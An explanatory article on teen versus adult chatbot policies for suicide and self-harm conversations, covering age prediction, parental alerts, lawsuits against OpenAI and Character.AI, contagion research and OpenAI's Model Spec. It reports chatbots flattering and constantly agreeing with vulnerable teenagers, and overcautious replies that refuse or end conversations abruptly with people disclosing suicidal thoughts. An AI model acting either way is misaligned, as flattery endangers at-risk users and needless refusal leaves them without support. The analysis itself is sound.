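# Separate Teen and Adult Policies for Chatbot Conversations About Self-Harm

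## What is a separate self-harm policy for teenagers, and why did it appear in 2025?

A split policy is a set of chatbot rules that treats conversations about suicide and self-harm differently for users under 18 and for adults. Three companies moved towards such policies in 2025: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Meta, which runs chatbots inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp; and Character.AI, whose users talk with invented personas. A full split policy includes a way to identify users under 18, stricter rules for what the chatbot may write to them, and a message to a parent in a crisis. These policies affect a large group, since roughly 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, according to the nonprofit Common Sense Media, cited in the Los Angeles Times (2025).

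In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, explained the new rules using the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for help with a story that depicts a suicide. He wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult with such a story, although by default it should not give instructions for suicide. For teenagers, the company would train it to avoid the subject even in creative writing. A 16-year-old with a writing assignment would therefore be refused help that a 40-year-old novelist would get.

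The system chooses between the two responses using the age group attached to the account, which can be wrong. A 16-year-old treated as an adult (a missed minor) gets the draft, and a novelist treated as under 18 (a misplaced adult) gets the refusal.

### The chain from age signal to alert

A separate policy for teenagers depends on an age signal. Age assurance is the general term for any method of establishing a user's age or age group. The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the user types a date of birth, but teenagers can type a false one. OpenAI's answer was age prediction, in which a model uses account data and behaviour to estimate the probability that a user is under 18, without the user having to do anything. Age verification confirms a user's age with more certainty, but the user has to provide a selfie, an identity document or both, usually to an outside company.

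OpenAI planned to predict users' ages first and use verification to correct mistakes. Smalley reported in *OpenAI to predict ages* that the company would place users in the under-18 version whenever it was not confident of their age, and would give adults ways to prove theirs. This kind of verification mostly corrects the cases where adults are placed in the under-18 version, since they have a good reason to send in a document. A minor placed in the adult version has no reason to report the mistake and may well prefer that version.

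The age group then determines which rules apply to the reply. Users who say they are under 18, or whom the system judges to be under 18, get the teen experience, a version of the chatbot with extra restrictions. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, includes Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. These rules cover only the chatbot's replies, and a reply, even a refusal, goes only to the teenager who asked.

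To alert someone else, a company also needs risk detection, which is software that scans messages for signs of danger. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from passing thoughts to a plan with intent. Acute distress is the companies' term for signs that a user may be in serious and near-term danger of self-harm. Many people have suicidal ideation without being in acute distress, so a company has to choose how much evidence it requires before it acts. Judging the evidence is difficult because a short story may use the vocabulary of a crisis when its writer is not in one, while a user who is in crisis may write a flat, ordinary-sounding sentence.

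Human review comes next. Smalley reported that under OpenAI's plan, company officials would get a notification when a young user tried to discuss suicide, so that they could contact the parents. Safe on Social's *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026), an advocacy press release, describes the later arrangement similarly, with a reviewer deciding whether anything goes to the parent.

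The last step is the parental alert, a message telling a parent that a teenager's conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. It requires a linked account, which means the teenager has agreed to connect their account to a parent's or guardian's. Altman also wrote in his announcement that if OpenAI could not reach the parents of a user with suicidal ideation, it would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

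So an alert needs a correct age group, a linked account, a detector that picks up the danger, a reviewer who agrees and a message that the parent reads in time. For illustration, if each of these worked nine times in ten and they failed independently, the parent of a teenager in danger would hear of it in time in about 59% of cases (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). The stricter conversation rules are less fragile because they depend only on the age signal and the model's behaviour.

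### Two deaths and two lawsuits

The complaint that a chatbot company had no way to reach an adult predates the separate teen policies. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in federal court, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. According to *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), her lawyers repeatedly said that the company had few, if any, ways to protect him or to tell an adult how often he was chatting and about what.

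The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether Garcia was right. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the agreement covered Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired the founders in 2024. The defendants also settled four other cases. Dawn reported that the suits were in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the parties had not disclosed the terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case.

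The second case concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software analysed every message he sent, gave each a probability score for self-harm among other categories, and flagged 377 of them, 181 with scores above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that ChatGPT's memory, which stores details from earlier conversations, had recorded that he was 16.

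If that account is right, OpenAI already had two parts of the chain, an age signal and a detector, but had not connected them to any person. Edelson and colleagues allege that the company never stopped a conversation, although it could end dangerous conversations, redirect users to help or flag messages for human review, and did block users who asked for copyrighted text. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quoted the same allegation when the parents first filed. The options did not include alerting the parents. The Los Angeles Times reported that week that OpenAI was still planning its parental controls.

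Even if OpenAI had sent only messages scoring above 90% to a human reviewer, the reviewer would have received 23 from Raine's account in about seven months. With a 50% threshold, the reviewer would have received 181. But nobody can tell from one user's history how many people in no danger would have crossed the same threshold, and a company needs to know that before it starts contacting families.

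OpenAI denies responsibility. In a filing of 25 November 2025, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that he had broken the terms of use and deliberately worked around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family and their lawyers dispute this and accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o, the model Raine used, despite concerns about its flattery and safety.

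The counts of 377 flags and more than 100 referrals can both be true. Referrals leave it to the teenager to act. Much of the argument for parental alerts, which involve someone else, rests on cases in which referrals were not enough, as Raine's parents allege.

### Five weeks in 2025

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document of chatbot standards had permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The report was not mainly about self-harm, but it raised doubts about all of Meta's rules for minors. By the end of the month, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers and to point them to expert help instead.

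On 25 August, California's attorney general and 44 others warned 12 companies, including OpenAI, that they would be held accountable for products that exposed children to harmful content. In September, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and child safety.

On 26 August, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post on its safeguards, which said it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement because it wanted to respect users' privacy. The company planned controls that would let parents know how their teenagers used ChatGPT, and it was exploring an emergency contact whom a teenager could reach in acute distress. Three weeks later, Altman put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and OpenAI's plan for them now included involving the authorities.

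Altman's post appeared on 16 September, the same day Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee about the harms of chatbots. TechCrunch's *Google and Character.AI negotiate first major settlements in teen chatbot death cases* quotes Garcia telling the Senate that companies must be "legally accountable" when they knowingly design technologies that kill children. Altman mentioned neither the hearing nor the lawsuit. He presented the decision as a choice between conflicting principles, made after talks with experts. That may be an honest account of the reasoning, but it hardly explains the timing. If the Raine complaint is accurate, OpenAI's software had been scoring messages for self-harm for months before the company announced a plan to tell parents, and what had changed by September was outside pressure.

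### From plans to products

OpenAI released parental controls with linked accounts at the end of September 2025 and began to roll out age prediction in January 2026. In August 2026 it combined them as ChatGPT for Teens. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, reported in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October, that its testers had discussed suicidal thoughts and self-harm on more than a dozen new linked accounts and that no alert had arrived. OpenAI told the broadcaster WHYY that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice (*Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety*). Chakarian (2026) noted in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the company had also released its first report on teenagers' use of its products.

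A newer lawsuit concerns a death that came after the promises. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT had his age and that on 30 March he asked it about ending his life. They claim that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities in the 23 days before his death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents the family, announced the suit on 16 October together with two others. Whether the boy's account was linked to a parent's will matter a good deal, since without a link the alert cannot reach a parent.

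In *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine case with other ChatGPT suits in California on 3 February. In August another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the local news site The San Francisco Focal. The same article describes the central legal dispute, whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and if the court agrees, the stricter standards of product liability law will not apply. The families want to treat the chatbot's design as a defect. Separately, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's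 courts on 14 October, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.

The main moves by the three companies since August 2025 were these:

| Date | Company | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI | Announces plans for parental controls |
| Late August 2025 | Meta | Says it is training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers |
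| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI | Announces age prediction, stricter rules for teenagers and contact with parents in a crisis |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | Releases parental controls with linked accounts |
| October 2025 | Character.AI | Announces that it will bar under-18s from open-ended chat |
| January 2026 | Character.AI | Agrees to settle the Garcia case and four others |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Begins to roll out age prediction |
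| January 2026 | Meta | Announces a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Announces ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Publishes its first report on teenagers' use |

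## Why should a chatbot's response to suicidal thoughts depend on age?

In his September 2025 post, Altman put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers but not for adults. He wanted to extend adults' freedom "as far as possible without causing harm", and he argued that conversations with a chatbot deserve the same legal protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He justified the difference briefly, saying that the technology is new and powerful and that minors need significant protection, but cited no evidence that suicidal teenagers differ from suicidal adults.

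The argument needs such evidence, and different parts of the policy need different kinds because they depend on claims that could be true independently of one another. Stricter rules on what the chatbot writes make sense if teenagers are more impulsive than adults, or more likely to imitate a suicide they read about. Alerts make sense if teenagers have guardians who can act. Exempting adults makes sense only if they have a stronger claim than teenagers to privacy and to reading and writing about suicide.

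### Impulse control does not mature at 18

The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists, supports treating young users differently from adults. Its chief of psychology testified to a Senate subcommittee on the day Altman's post appeared. In that testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025) explained that the brain regions behind emotion and the craving for attention mature quickly at puberty, while the prefrontal cortex, which handles impulse control and risk assessment, does not fully mature until the mid-20s. Teenagers therefore want approval badly and have "weak brakes", and a chatbot that constantly agrees with them exploits both. He concluded that young people should not use AI systems designed for adults unless those systems have safeguards suited to young people's development.

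Three months later OpenAI published its Under-18 Principles with a statement from the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, who encouraged developers to take "a more protective approach for younger users". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the APA had reviewed an early draft. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) announced joint work on guidance for parents and clinicians. Prinstein's testimony came before all of this, so it carries more weight as an independent view.

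But Prinstein's testimony is a weak basis for setting the cutoff at 18. He defines adolescence as roughly ages 10 to 25, and if weak impulse control is the reason for stricter rules, that reason applies almost as strongly to a 19-year-old as to a 17-year-old. His evidence is also indirect, because the chatbot research he described dealt with flattery, trust and loneliness, not with how teenagers and adults in a suicidal crisis respond to the same reply. He acknowledged that technology moves faster than research and that some of his citations were preprints and preliminary data.

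### Are teenagers more open to suicide contagion?

Suicide contagion means that exposure to one suicide, real or fictional, raises the risk of others. It is relevant to Altman's example of the short story because a rule against fiction about suicide assumes that such fiction can do harm. The best-known test came on 31 March 2017, when Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenage girl who dies by suicide and leaves recordings that blame the people around her.

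Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, used monthly US death records from 2013 to 2017, which contained 180,655 suicides at ages 10 to 64. They modelled the seasonal pattern and the rising trend, then looked for a jump in April 2017. As a check they ran the same analysis on homicides, which a television drama about suicide should not affect, and found no change. The suicide results differed by age (the yearly rates here are their monthly averages multiplied by 12):

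| Age | Suicides per 100,000 a year before the release | Change in the month after the release | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | 4.2 | +29% | +9% to +53% |
| 18–29 | 14.6 | +7% | −2% to +18% |
| 30–64 | 18.0 | +3% | −5% to +12% |

Only the rise among minors was statistically significant. Using a separate forecasting model, the researchers estimated 195 additional deaths among people aged 10 to 17 by the end of the year.

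This does not establish the difference between age groups that a split at 18 requires, because a result can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the groups as independent, puts the jump among minors at 1.21 times that among 18- to 29-year-olds, with a 95% interval from about 0.99 to 1.46. The interval includes 1, so the difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

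Other studies place the age boundary elsewhere or find no effect. *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, 2019) also found an increase in the three months after the release, but among people aged 10 to 19. In Ontario, Sinyor and colleagues found 24% more suicides than in earlier years at ages 10 to 19 and 23% more at ages 20 to 29, according to *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a 2023 review by Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues. *Demographic Risk Factors for Suicide among Youths in The Netherlands* found no rise among young people there in March or April 2017.

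The American finding is in dispute. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, removed the long-term trend and the correlation between neighbouring months from the same data. The April rise among boys remained, but there was an equally large rise in March, when the show was available only on the last day. He also pointed out that the increase appeared in boys, although the story centres on a girl. Bridge and colleagues had expected girls to be more affected, but their estimate for girls was a non-significant 15% increase.

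The original team replied in *Formal Comment* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) that Netflix had been showing trailers since 1 March, that the series also includes a boy's suicide attempt, and that Romer had ignored seasonal changes in suicide rates. Romer's *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020) answered that Google searches about suicide had not risen before early April, and that the team's forecasts assumed a straight-line trend when the rate among boys was accelerating. In a later study, summarised by Guinovart and colleagues, he also adjusted for seasonal changes and found no effect at ages 10 to 29. Netflix had also told AFP that some spikes among girls came before the show (*'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides*, 2019).

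Romer's argument about March is stronger, because the trailer explanation requires a few minutes of advertising to have done about as much harm as thirteen episodes. Guinovart and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of the series and concluded that the methods could not establish a causal link.

The evidence for contagion is stronger for news about real people's suicides. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* cites an earlier analysis in which suicides rose by 8% to 18% in the one to two months after reports of a celebrity's suicide. That figure covers the whole population, so it isn't a reason to protect only minors.

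A history of suicidal thoughts may matter more than age. Guinovart and colleagues report that Zimerman and colleagues surveyed 21,062 people aged 12 to 19 who had watched the whole first season. Among those who had previously had suicidal thoughts, 16.5% reported more of them after watching and 59.2% reported fewer. Among those who had not, 6.4% reported more. Within this one age group, the share reporting more suicidal thoughts was more than twice as high among those with a history of them. The researchers recruited viewers through Facebook advertisements, so these percentages do not describe teenagers in general.

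All of these studies are about watching a series, whereas a chatbot writes a story for one person who has asked for it. That could be less dangerous than a heavily promoted drama with a mass audience. It could also be more dangerous, because users can put their own circumstances into the plot, and several of the surveys linked suicidal thoughts to strong identification with the main character. OpenAI's rule against such fiction for teenagers is therefore a precaution based on analogy.

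### Guardians, privacy and the freedom to write

The claim about guardians is the strongest. A 15-year-old normally has an adult responsible for them who can arrange care and stay with them through a bad night. But without a message, that adult may not know anything is wrong. Nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 seek mental health advice from chatbots, and most of them tell nobody, according to a national survey described in Science News' *More young people are looking to AI chatbots for mental health help*. Prinstein told the senators that most parents have no experience of the chatbots their children use.

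Teenagers have guardians, which justifies telling a guardian about a teenager's suicidal thoughts, except in some cases where a parent is part of the danger. Wording the chatbot's reply differently for teenagers would need separate support from the evidence on impulsivity or contagion.

Adults have no default contact for a company to notify, equivalent to a teenager's parents. Many 18-year-olds still live with their parents, but they are now entitled to decide who hears about their health. An adult can still choose someone in advance, an option OpenAI calls Trusted Contact.

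Adults do not get complete privacy either, despite Altman's comparison with doctors and lawyers. In the same post, he wrote that the most critical risks, including threats to someone's life, may go to a human reviewer. So the teen and adult policies differ in whether anyone outside the company hears of the danger, and whether the user chose that person.

The freedom to write about suicide is harder to reserve for adults. A 16-year-old who has lost a friend, or who has to write an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, has a good claim to it, as a novelist does. In a survey by Lauricella and colleagues about the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, 56% to 71% said the series had helped them talk with their parents about suicide and depression. Guinovart and colleagues note that this research group received indirect funding from Netflix, so the figure should be treated with some caution. Still, a rule that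 bars teenagers from discussing suicide also prevents some of those conversations, which leaves teenagers worse off.

### The case for one policy

Minors are less likely to die by suicide than young adults, so a higher death rate cannot justify separate policies. Bridge and colleagues found that the rate at ages 18 to 29 was about three and a half times the rate at 10 to 17. Minors accounted for roughly 116 of the 2,961 suicides in an average month at ages 10 to 64, or about 4%. The data end in 2017 and count only deaths, not attempts or suicidal thoughts. Because the youngest group combines 10-year-olds with 17-year-olds, the data also cannot show what happens in the months around an eighteenth birthday. But they do not support the idea that risk drops once people become adults.

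The same death counts also matter when comparing the contagion results. A 29% rise on 116 deaths is about 34 more deaths in a month. A 7% rise on the 651 monthly deaths at ages 18 to 29 would be a larger increase, about 46 deaths, though the 7% estimate may be due entirely to chance.

A high adult rate weakens the assumption that adults can safely go without the teen rules, but it does not prove that the rules would save adults. That depends on how many deaths the rules prevent and what drawbacks they have for everyone else, and nobody has measured either for any age group.

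Lawsuits support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits* counted at least eight suits against OpenAI. One was the Raine case, and the others concerned three suicides and four episodes of what the article calls AI-induced psychosis. The article gives no ages for those seven people. Even a flawless teen policy would not have applied to any of them who were over 18.

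The weakness of a fixed age cutoff is easiest to see when a user turns 18. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the company warns the user about a week ahead, then turns off the teen protections by default. The link to the parent's account ends, and so do the safety notifications. The user can turn on a setting that reduces sensitive content, but this restores only some of the protections. They can also accept a new invitation from the parent. OpenAI describes no delay for an account that has recently triggered an alert.

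A teenager in danger on Monday thus falls under a different rule on Tuesday, although the danger has not changed. Ending the automatic parental link is defensible, because an adult should decide who receives such messages. It is much harder to justify letting the protections in the conversation itself lapse unless the user acts. OpenAI could leave them on and let the user switch them off, which would respect the same freedom without relying on a person in crisis to find a settings menu.

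### Protecting everyone, or protecting by degree

One alternative is to apply the stricter teen rules to everyone. The chatbot would not need to know users' ages, so no minors would be missed and no adults would have to submit an identity document to avoid the teen rules. Part of this policy already exists, since the default refusal to give suicide instructions described in Altman's post also covers adults. Netflix offers a precedent. After two years of argument about young viewers, it edited the series' suicide scene in July 2019 for viewers of every age.

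A uniform policy that restricted these conversations would burden adults who want to write or talk about suicide, including some who are in danger and others who are not. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes part of the demand for these tools to loneliness, a shortage of clinicians and the cost of care for people without adequate insurance. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide may end the only conversation such a person is having. A uniform policy is therefore most attractive for measures that barely inconvenience a safe user, such as a prompt referral to a helpline, and least attractive for a ban on fiction.

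A company could also set different rules for several age bands. Evans's phrase about younger users and Prinstein's account of a brain that matures into the mid-20s both fit this approach better than they fit a single cut-off. The company might rule out fiction about suicide for 13-year-olds, allow 17-year-olds to write about it with care, and keep some protections on by default until 25. The rules would then change less abruptly as users got older. But every extra boundary needs an age estimate accurate enough to place people on the right side of it, and a system that struggles to tell 17 from 18 will not do better at telling 15 from 16.

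A company could instead base its rules on signs of risk, responding to what users of any age write and how their messages change over weeks. This fits the finding that the viewers who got worse differed from the rest in having a history of suicidal thoughts. Age would still be one consideration among several.

Suppose an alert does *b* units of good when the user is in danger and *c* units of harm when they are not. If the estimated probability of danger is *p*, an alert is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means *p* must be above *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* is 20 and *c* is 1 for teens, their threshold is about 5%. Now suppose a false alert does four times as much harm to an adult, because it breaks a confidence and the person who receives it has no responsibility for them. The adult threshold is then about 17%. These values are invented, but the reasoning supports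 still sending alerts about adults, at a higher threshold. However, adults have a higher suicide rate, so the same message should, other things being equal, indicate more danger when it comes from an adult, which makes an alert more likely to be worthwhile.

This approach depends on the detector, which has to estimate *p* well and monitor adults' conversations as closely as teenagers'. Altman's post already allows automated monitoring of adults for the gravest risks, so OpenAI would be extending a practice it has accepted in principle. But adults who know that a relative may be told what they type have a reason to withhold information the detector needs.

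## What does the chatbot do differently for a teenager?

In a September 2025 post, Altman said ChatGPT would help an adult write a story about suicide but would avoid the subject altogether with a teenager. The rules OpenAI has published since then differ much less between the two groups. A teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts should get roughly the reply an adult gets, with more encouragement to involve a parent or another trusted adult. Meta has made a similar change. In August 2025 it was training its chatbots to steer teenagers away from the subject, and by July 2026 it wanted its assistant to acknowledge their feelings while directing them to help.

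These rules all describe what the companies intend. The 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that the models in use do not yet fully follow it.

### The rules for every user

Much of what ChatGPT should write to a suicidal teenager comes from rules that OpenAI wrote for users of all ages. Under the Model Spec's guidance on mental health, ChatGPT should acknowledge the user's feelings without judgment, gently encourage them to seek support and, where appropriate, give local crisis contacts. It should not diagnose, recommend a particular treatment, claim to know what the user is going through or offer unrealistic reassurance, and it should "never change or quit the conversation".

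OpenAI illustrates this with a user in the United States who feels they have let everyone down and might kill themselves. In the approved reply, the chatbot expresses sympathy, suggests talking to a friend, relative or counsellor, and gives a phone line and a text line. OpenAI also wrote three replies that break the rule. In one, the chatbot flatly states that it is not a therapist and gives a helpline number. In another, it cheerfully reminds the user of the good things in life. In the third, it declines to talk about the subject and proposes a different one.

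OpenAI counts the reply with the helpline number as a violation even though it contains a referral, presumably because it doesn't acknowledge what the user wrote.

The Model Spec also covers messages that only imply danger. In one example, a user who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks a shopping question that would be harmless in another context. OpenAI wants the chatbot to respond to the possible suicide risk and not answer the shopping question. The rule applies to adults as well as teenagers, and it will sometimes annoy users who were only shopping.

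### What became of the September promise

OpenAI published that edition of the Model Spec six weeks after Altman's post. Taken literally, his promise would have required the chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide with anyone under 18, but OpenAI now classed that refusal as a violation.

The Under-18 Principles followed on 18 December. In the announcement, OpenAI described safeguards already in place for teenagers, under which the model should "take extra care when discussing" riskier subjects, including suicide and self-harm. This wording implies that the model can still discuss these subjects with teenagers.

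The principles are also narrower than the September promise. OpenAI prohibits its models from romanticising suicide or self-harm, or giving instructions for either, whatever the user's age. For teenagers, OpenAI wrote, the model should keep to this boundary "regardless of whether the context is fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational". The model should therefore refuse to give a 15-year-old instructions, even if the teenager says they are for a story or a history project. But that wording does not rule out a story in which a character dies by suicide, as long as the story neither glamorises the death nor gives instructions.

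Other parts of the principles make a refusal more likely. The model should choose the safer option when a teenager's interest in intellectual freedom conflicts with a serious safety concern, and it should err on the side of caution when it is uncertain. A model could comply with the principles either by refusing every story about suicide or by helping with a restrained one. The published text therefore permits the rule that Altman announced but no longer requires it.

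The principles also include instructions specific to teenagers. The model should not teach minors how to hide messages, symptoms or supplies connected with unsafe behaviour from "trusted caregivers". When it declines a request, it should acknowledge the teenager's concern, offer something safer, such as coping strategies or educational material, and suggest a trusted adult or a professional. OpenAI's examples include teachers and counsellors as well as parents, which matters to a teenager whose parents are part of the problem. If the danger seems immediate, the model should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

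OpenAI revised the principles in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that under the revision, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The summary mentions no change to the self-harm rule, but the revision could change the wording of a reply in a crisis. In the approved reply in the Model Spec's shopping example, the chatbot says it is concerned for the user's safety. A strict reading of the new rule would remove that phrase for a teenager, and the chatbot would have to show warmth by describing the teenager's feelings without claiming any of its own.

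That same month OpenAI issued a system card, a report on a model's safety tests that accompanies its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) names four areas in which teenagers get stricter thresholds than adults: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and services. The list does not mention self-harm, and neither does the card's description of what the extra training for teenagers covers. The card introduces the list with "including", so it may be incomplete. The card also reports tests of self-harm replies against standards specific to teenagers, which suggests that OpenAI has such standards.

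The help pages are no clearer. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists content that the teen experience may reduce, such as gore, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. The list does not include self-harm. *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, OpenAI's short comparison of the adult and teen versions, has the broadest wording. It says that the model balances safety, helpfulness and autonomy for adults, and that OpenAI adds protections for teenagers against "exposure to or promotion of harmful topics", but it does not specify the topics.

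Together with the December text, these omissions suggest that OpenAI has dropped the blanket ban on the subject and kept a ban on dangerous content, most of which also applies to adults. Any one omission could be accidental on its own. Neither the December announcement nor the August one explains what happened to the September wording. OpenAI may have dropped the blanket ban because a chatbot cannot avoid the subject of suicide and also keep talking with a teenager who raises it.

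### What ChatGPT for Teens adds

OpenAI's current teen experience is ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026. Most of the features OpenAI describes are for schoolwork. Study Mode, which predates the launch, responds with guiding questions instead of a finished solution. A new homework reminder directs teenagers to Study Mode when they appear to be taking a shortcut. Parents or teenagers can also choose hours when Study Mode is on by default.

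The features that matter more to a teenager in distress include reminders to take breaks and repeated reminders that ChatGPT is an AI, both of which OpenAI presents as ways to support relationships with real people. OpenAI also lists self-harm first among the higher-risk areas with "age-appropriate model protections and product interventions", but the announcement does not specify what a teenager who mentions suicide will see, or whether a break reminder can appear during that conversation. Such a reminder might be sensible after two hours of algebra, but it could feel dismissive to someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts.

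### Meta moved away from refusal

Meta's August 2025 rule was close to Altman's promise. It told the chatbot to send teenagers to expert help instead of discussing suicide or self-harm with them. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a chatbot that followed this rule bluntly would be at fault even if it gave the right telephone number.

The wording had softened by October. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that Meta designed its AI characters not to engage in "age-inappropriate discussions" of these subjects with teenagers, or in conversations that encourage, promote or enable self-harm. "Age-inappropriate" implies that some discussions are acceptable. The characters would direct teenagers to expert resources "when appropriate", which also leaves room for a reply that does more than redirect.

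Mosseri and Wang also explained that Meta based its general standard for replies to teenagers on film ratings for ages 13 and over. Under this standard, a chatbot should not give a response that would seem out of place in a film suitable for that age. In April 2026 Meta added a note that the Motion Picture Association, the US film industry body, had not worked on its content settings and did not endorse them.

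Film ratings are a reasonable guide to how much a short story may show. They are much less useful when a teenager discloses suicidal thoughts, because they cover what an audience sees, not how to answer someone in danger.

In July 2026, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* described a review by more than 75 mental health clinicians who specialize in teenagers. They read responses from Meta's AI to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm, judged whether each response was appropriate for a teenager, and commented on what worked and what Meta could improve. Meta is using their feedback so that Meta AI, its general assistant, acknowledges a teenager's feelings when it directs them to support and "doesn't shut the conversation down too abruptly".

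That phrase suggests that some earlier replies ended conversations too abruptly. The announcement gives no ratings, sample replies or before-and-after comparison of the assistant, so readers cannot tell how many did. One participant, the psychologist Ji-yeon Lee, praised the review for considering the wider conversation, the follow-up and different levels of risk as well as the immediate reply. Her comment indicates that the method was sensible, but Meta chose the comment for its own announcement, and it does not measure how the assistant now behaves.

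The rules for the assistant have mattered more since January 2026, when Meta announced that it was pausing teenagers' access to AI characters. The assistant has two content settings for teenagers. Under the default, 13+, Meta wants the assistant to give age-appropriate answers and decline sensitive requests, such as a sexual conversation or a recipe for an alcoholic drink. Parents can choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, under which the assistant declines a broader range of prompts. Meta does not say whether that range includes fiction or schoolwork about suicide.

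### How a written rule reaches a reply

OpenAI has to build its published Under-18 Principles into the chatbot before they can change its replies. It starts by turning them into provisions of its safety policies, the more detailed rules on which it bases training and testing. These provisions specify where the limits for teenagers and adults differ.

OpenAI also trains the model on additional safety data so that, with teenagers, it refuses romantic roleplay, does not encourage age-restricted challenges and does not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The system card does not describe the data, but such data typically consist of example conversations with better and worse replies, and training makes replies like the better ones more likely. An unusual or very long conversation can weaken this tendency.

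The model also needs to apply the right rules to each user. According to OpenAI, the system around the model can attach information to a conversation indicating that the Under-18 Principles apply. The model then does not have to infer from the conversation alone which rules to follow. But if the age signal is wrong, the model will follow the wrong rules, however well it was trained.

OpenAI ranks its instructions to limit which rules a user can argue the model out of. No message from a user, an outside developer or even OpenAI's own system can override root-level rules, which rank highest. User-level rules are defaults that a user can change by asking. The Under-18 Principles are root-level, while the general guidance on supportive mental health conversations is user-level. An adult who has already seen the helpline number five times could probably tell ChatGPT to stop repeating it, but a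 teenager should not be able to switch off the teen rules with any message, including a claim to be a novelist.

Filters outside the chatbot model can limit what a teenager sees, and a written policy can be turned into such a filter. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents six teen safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a text-classification model that developers can download and run themselves. A developer gives this model a policy and the content to check, and the model uses reasoning to determine whether the content breaks the policy. The developer's software can then act on the result immediately or save it for later analysis.

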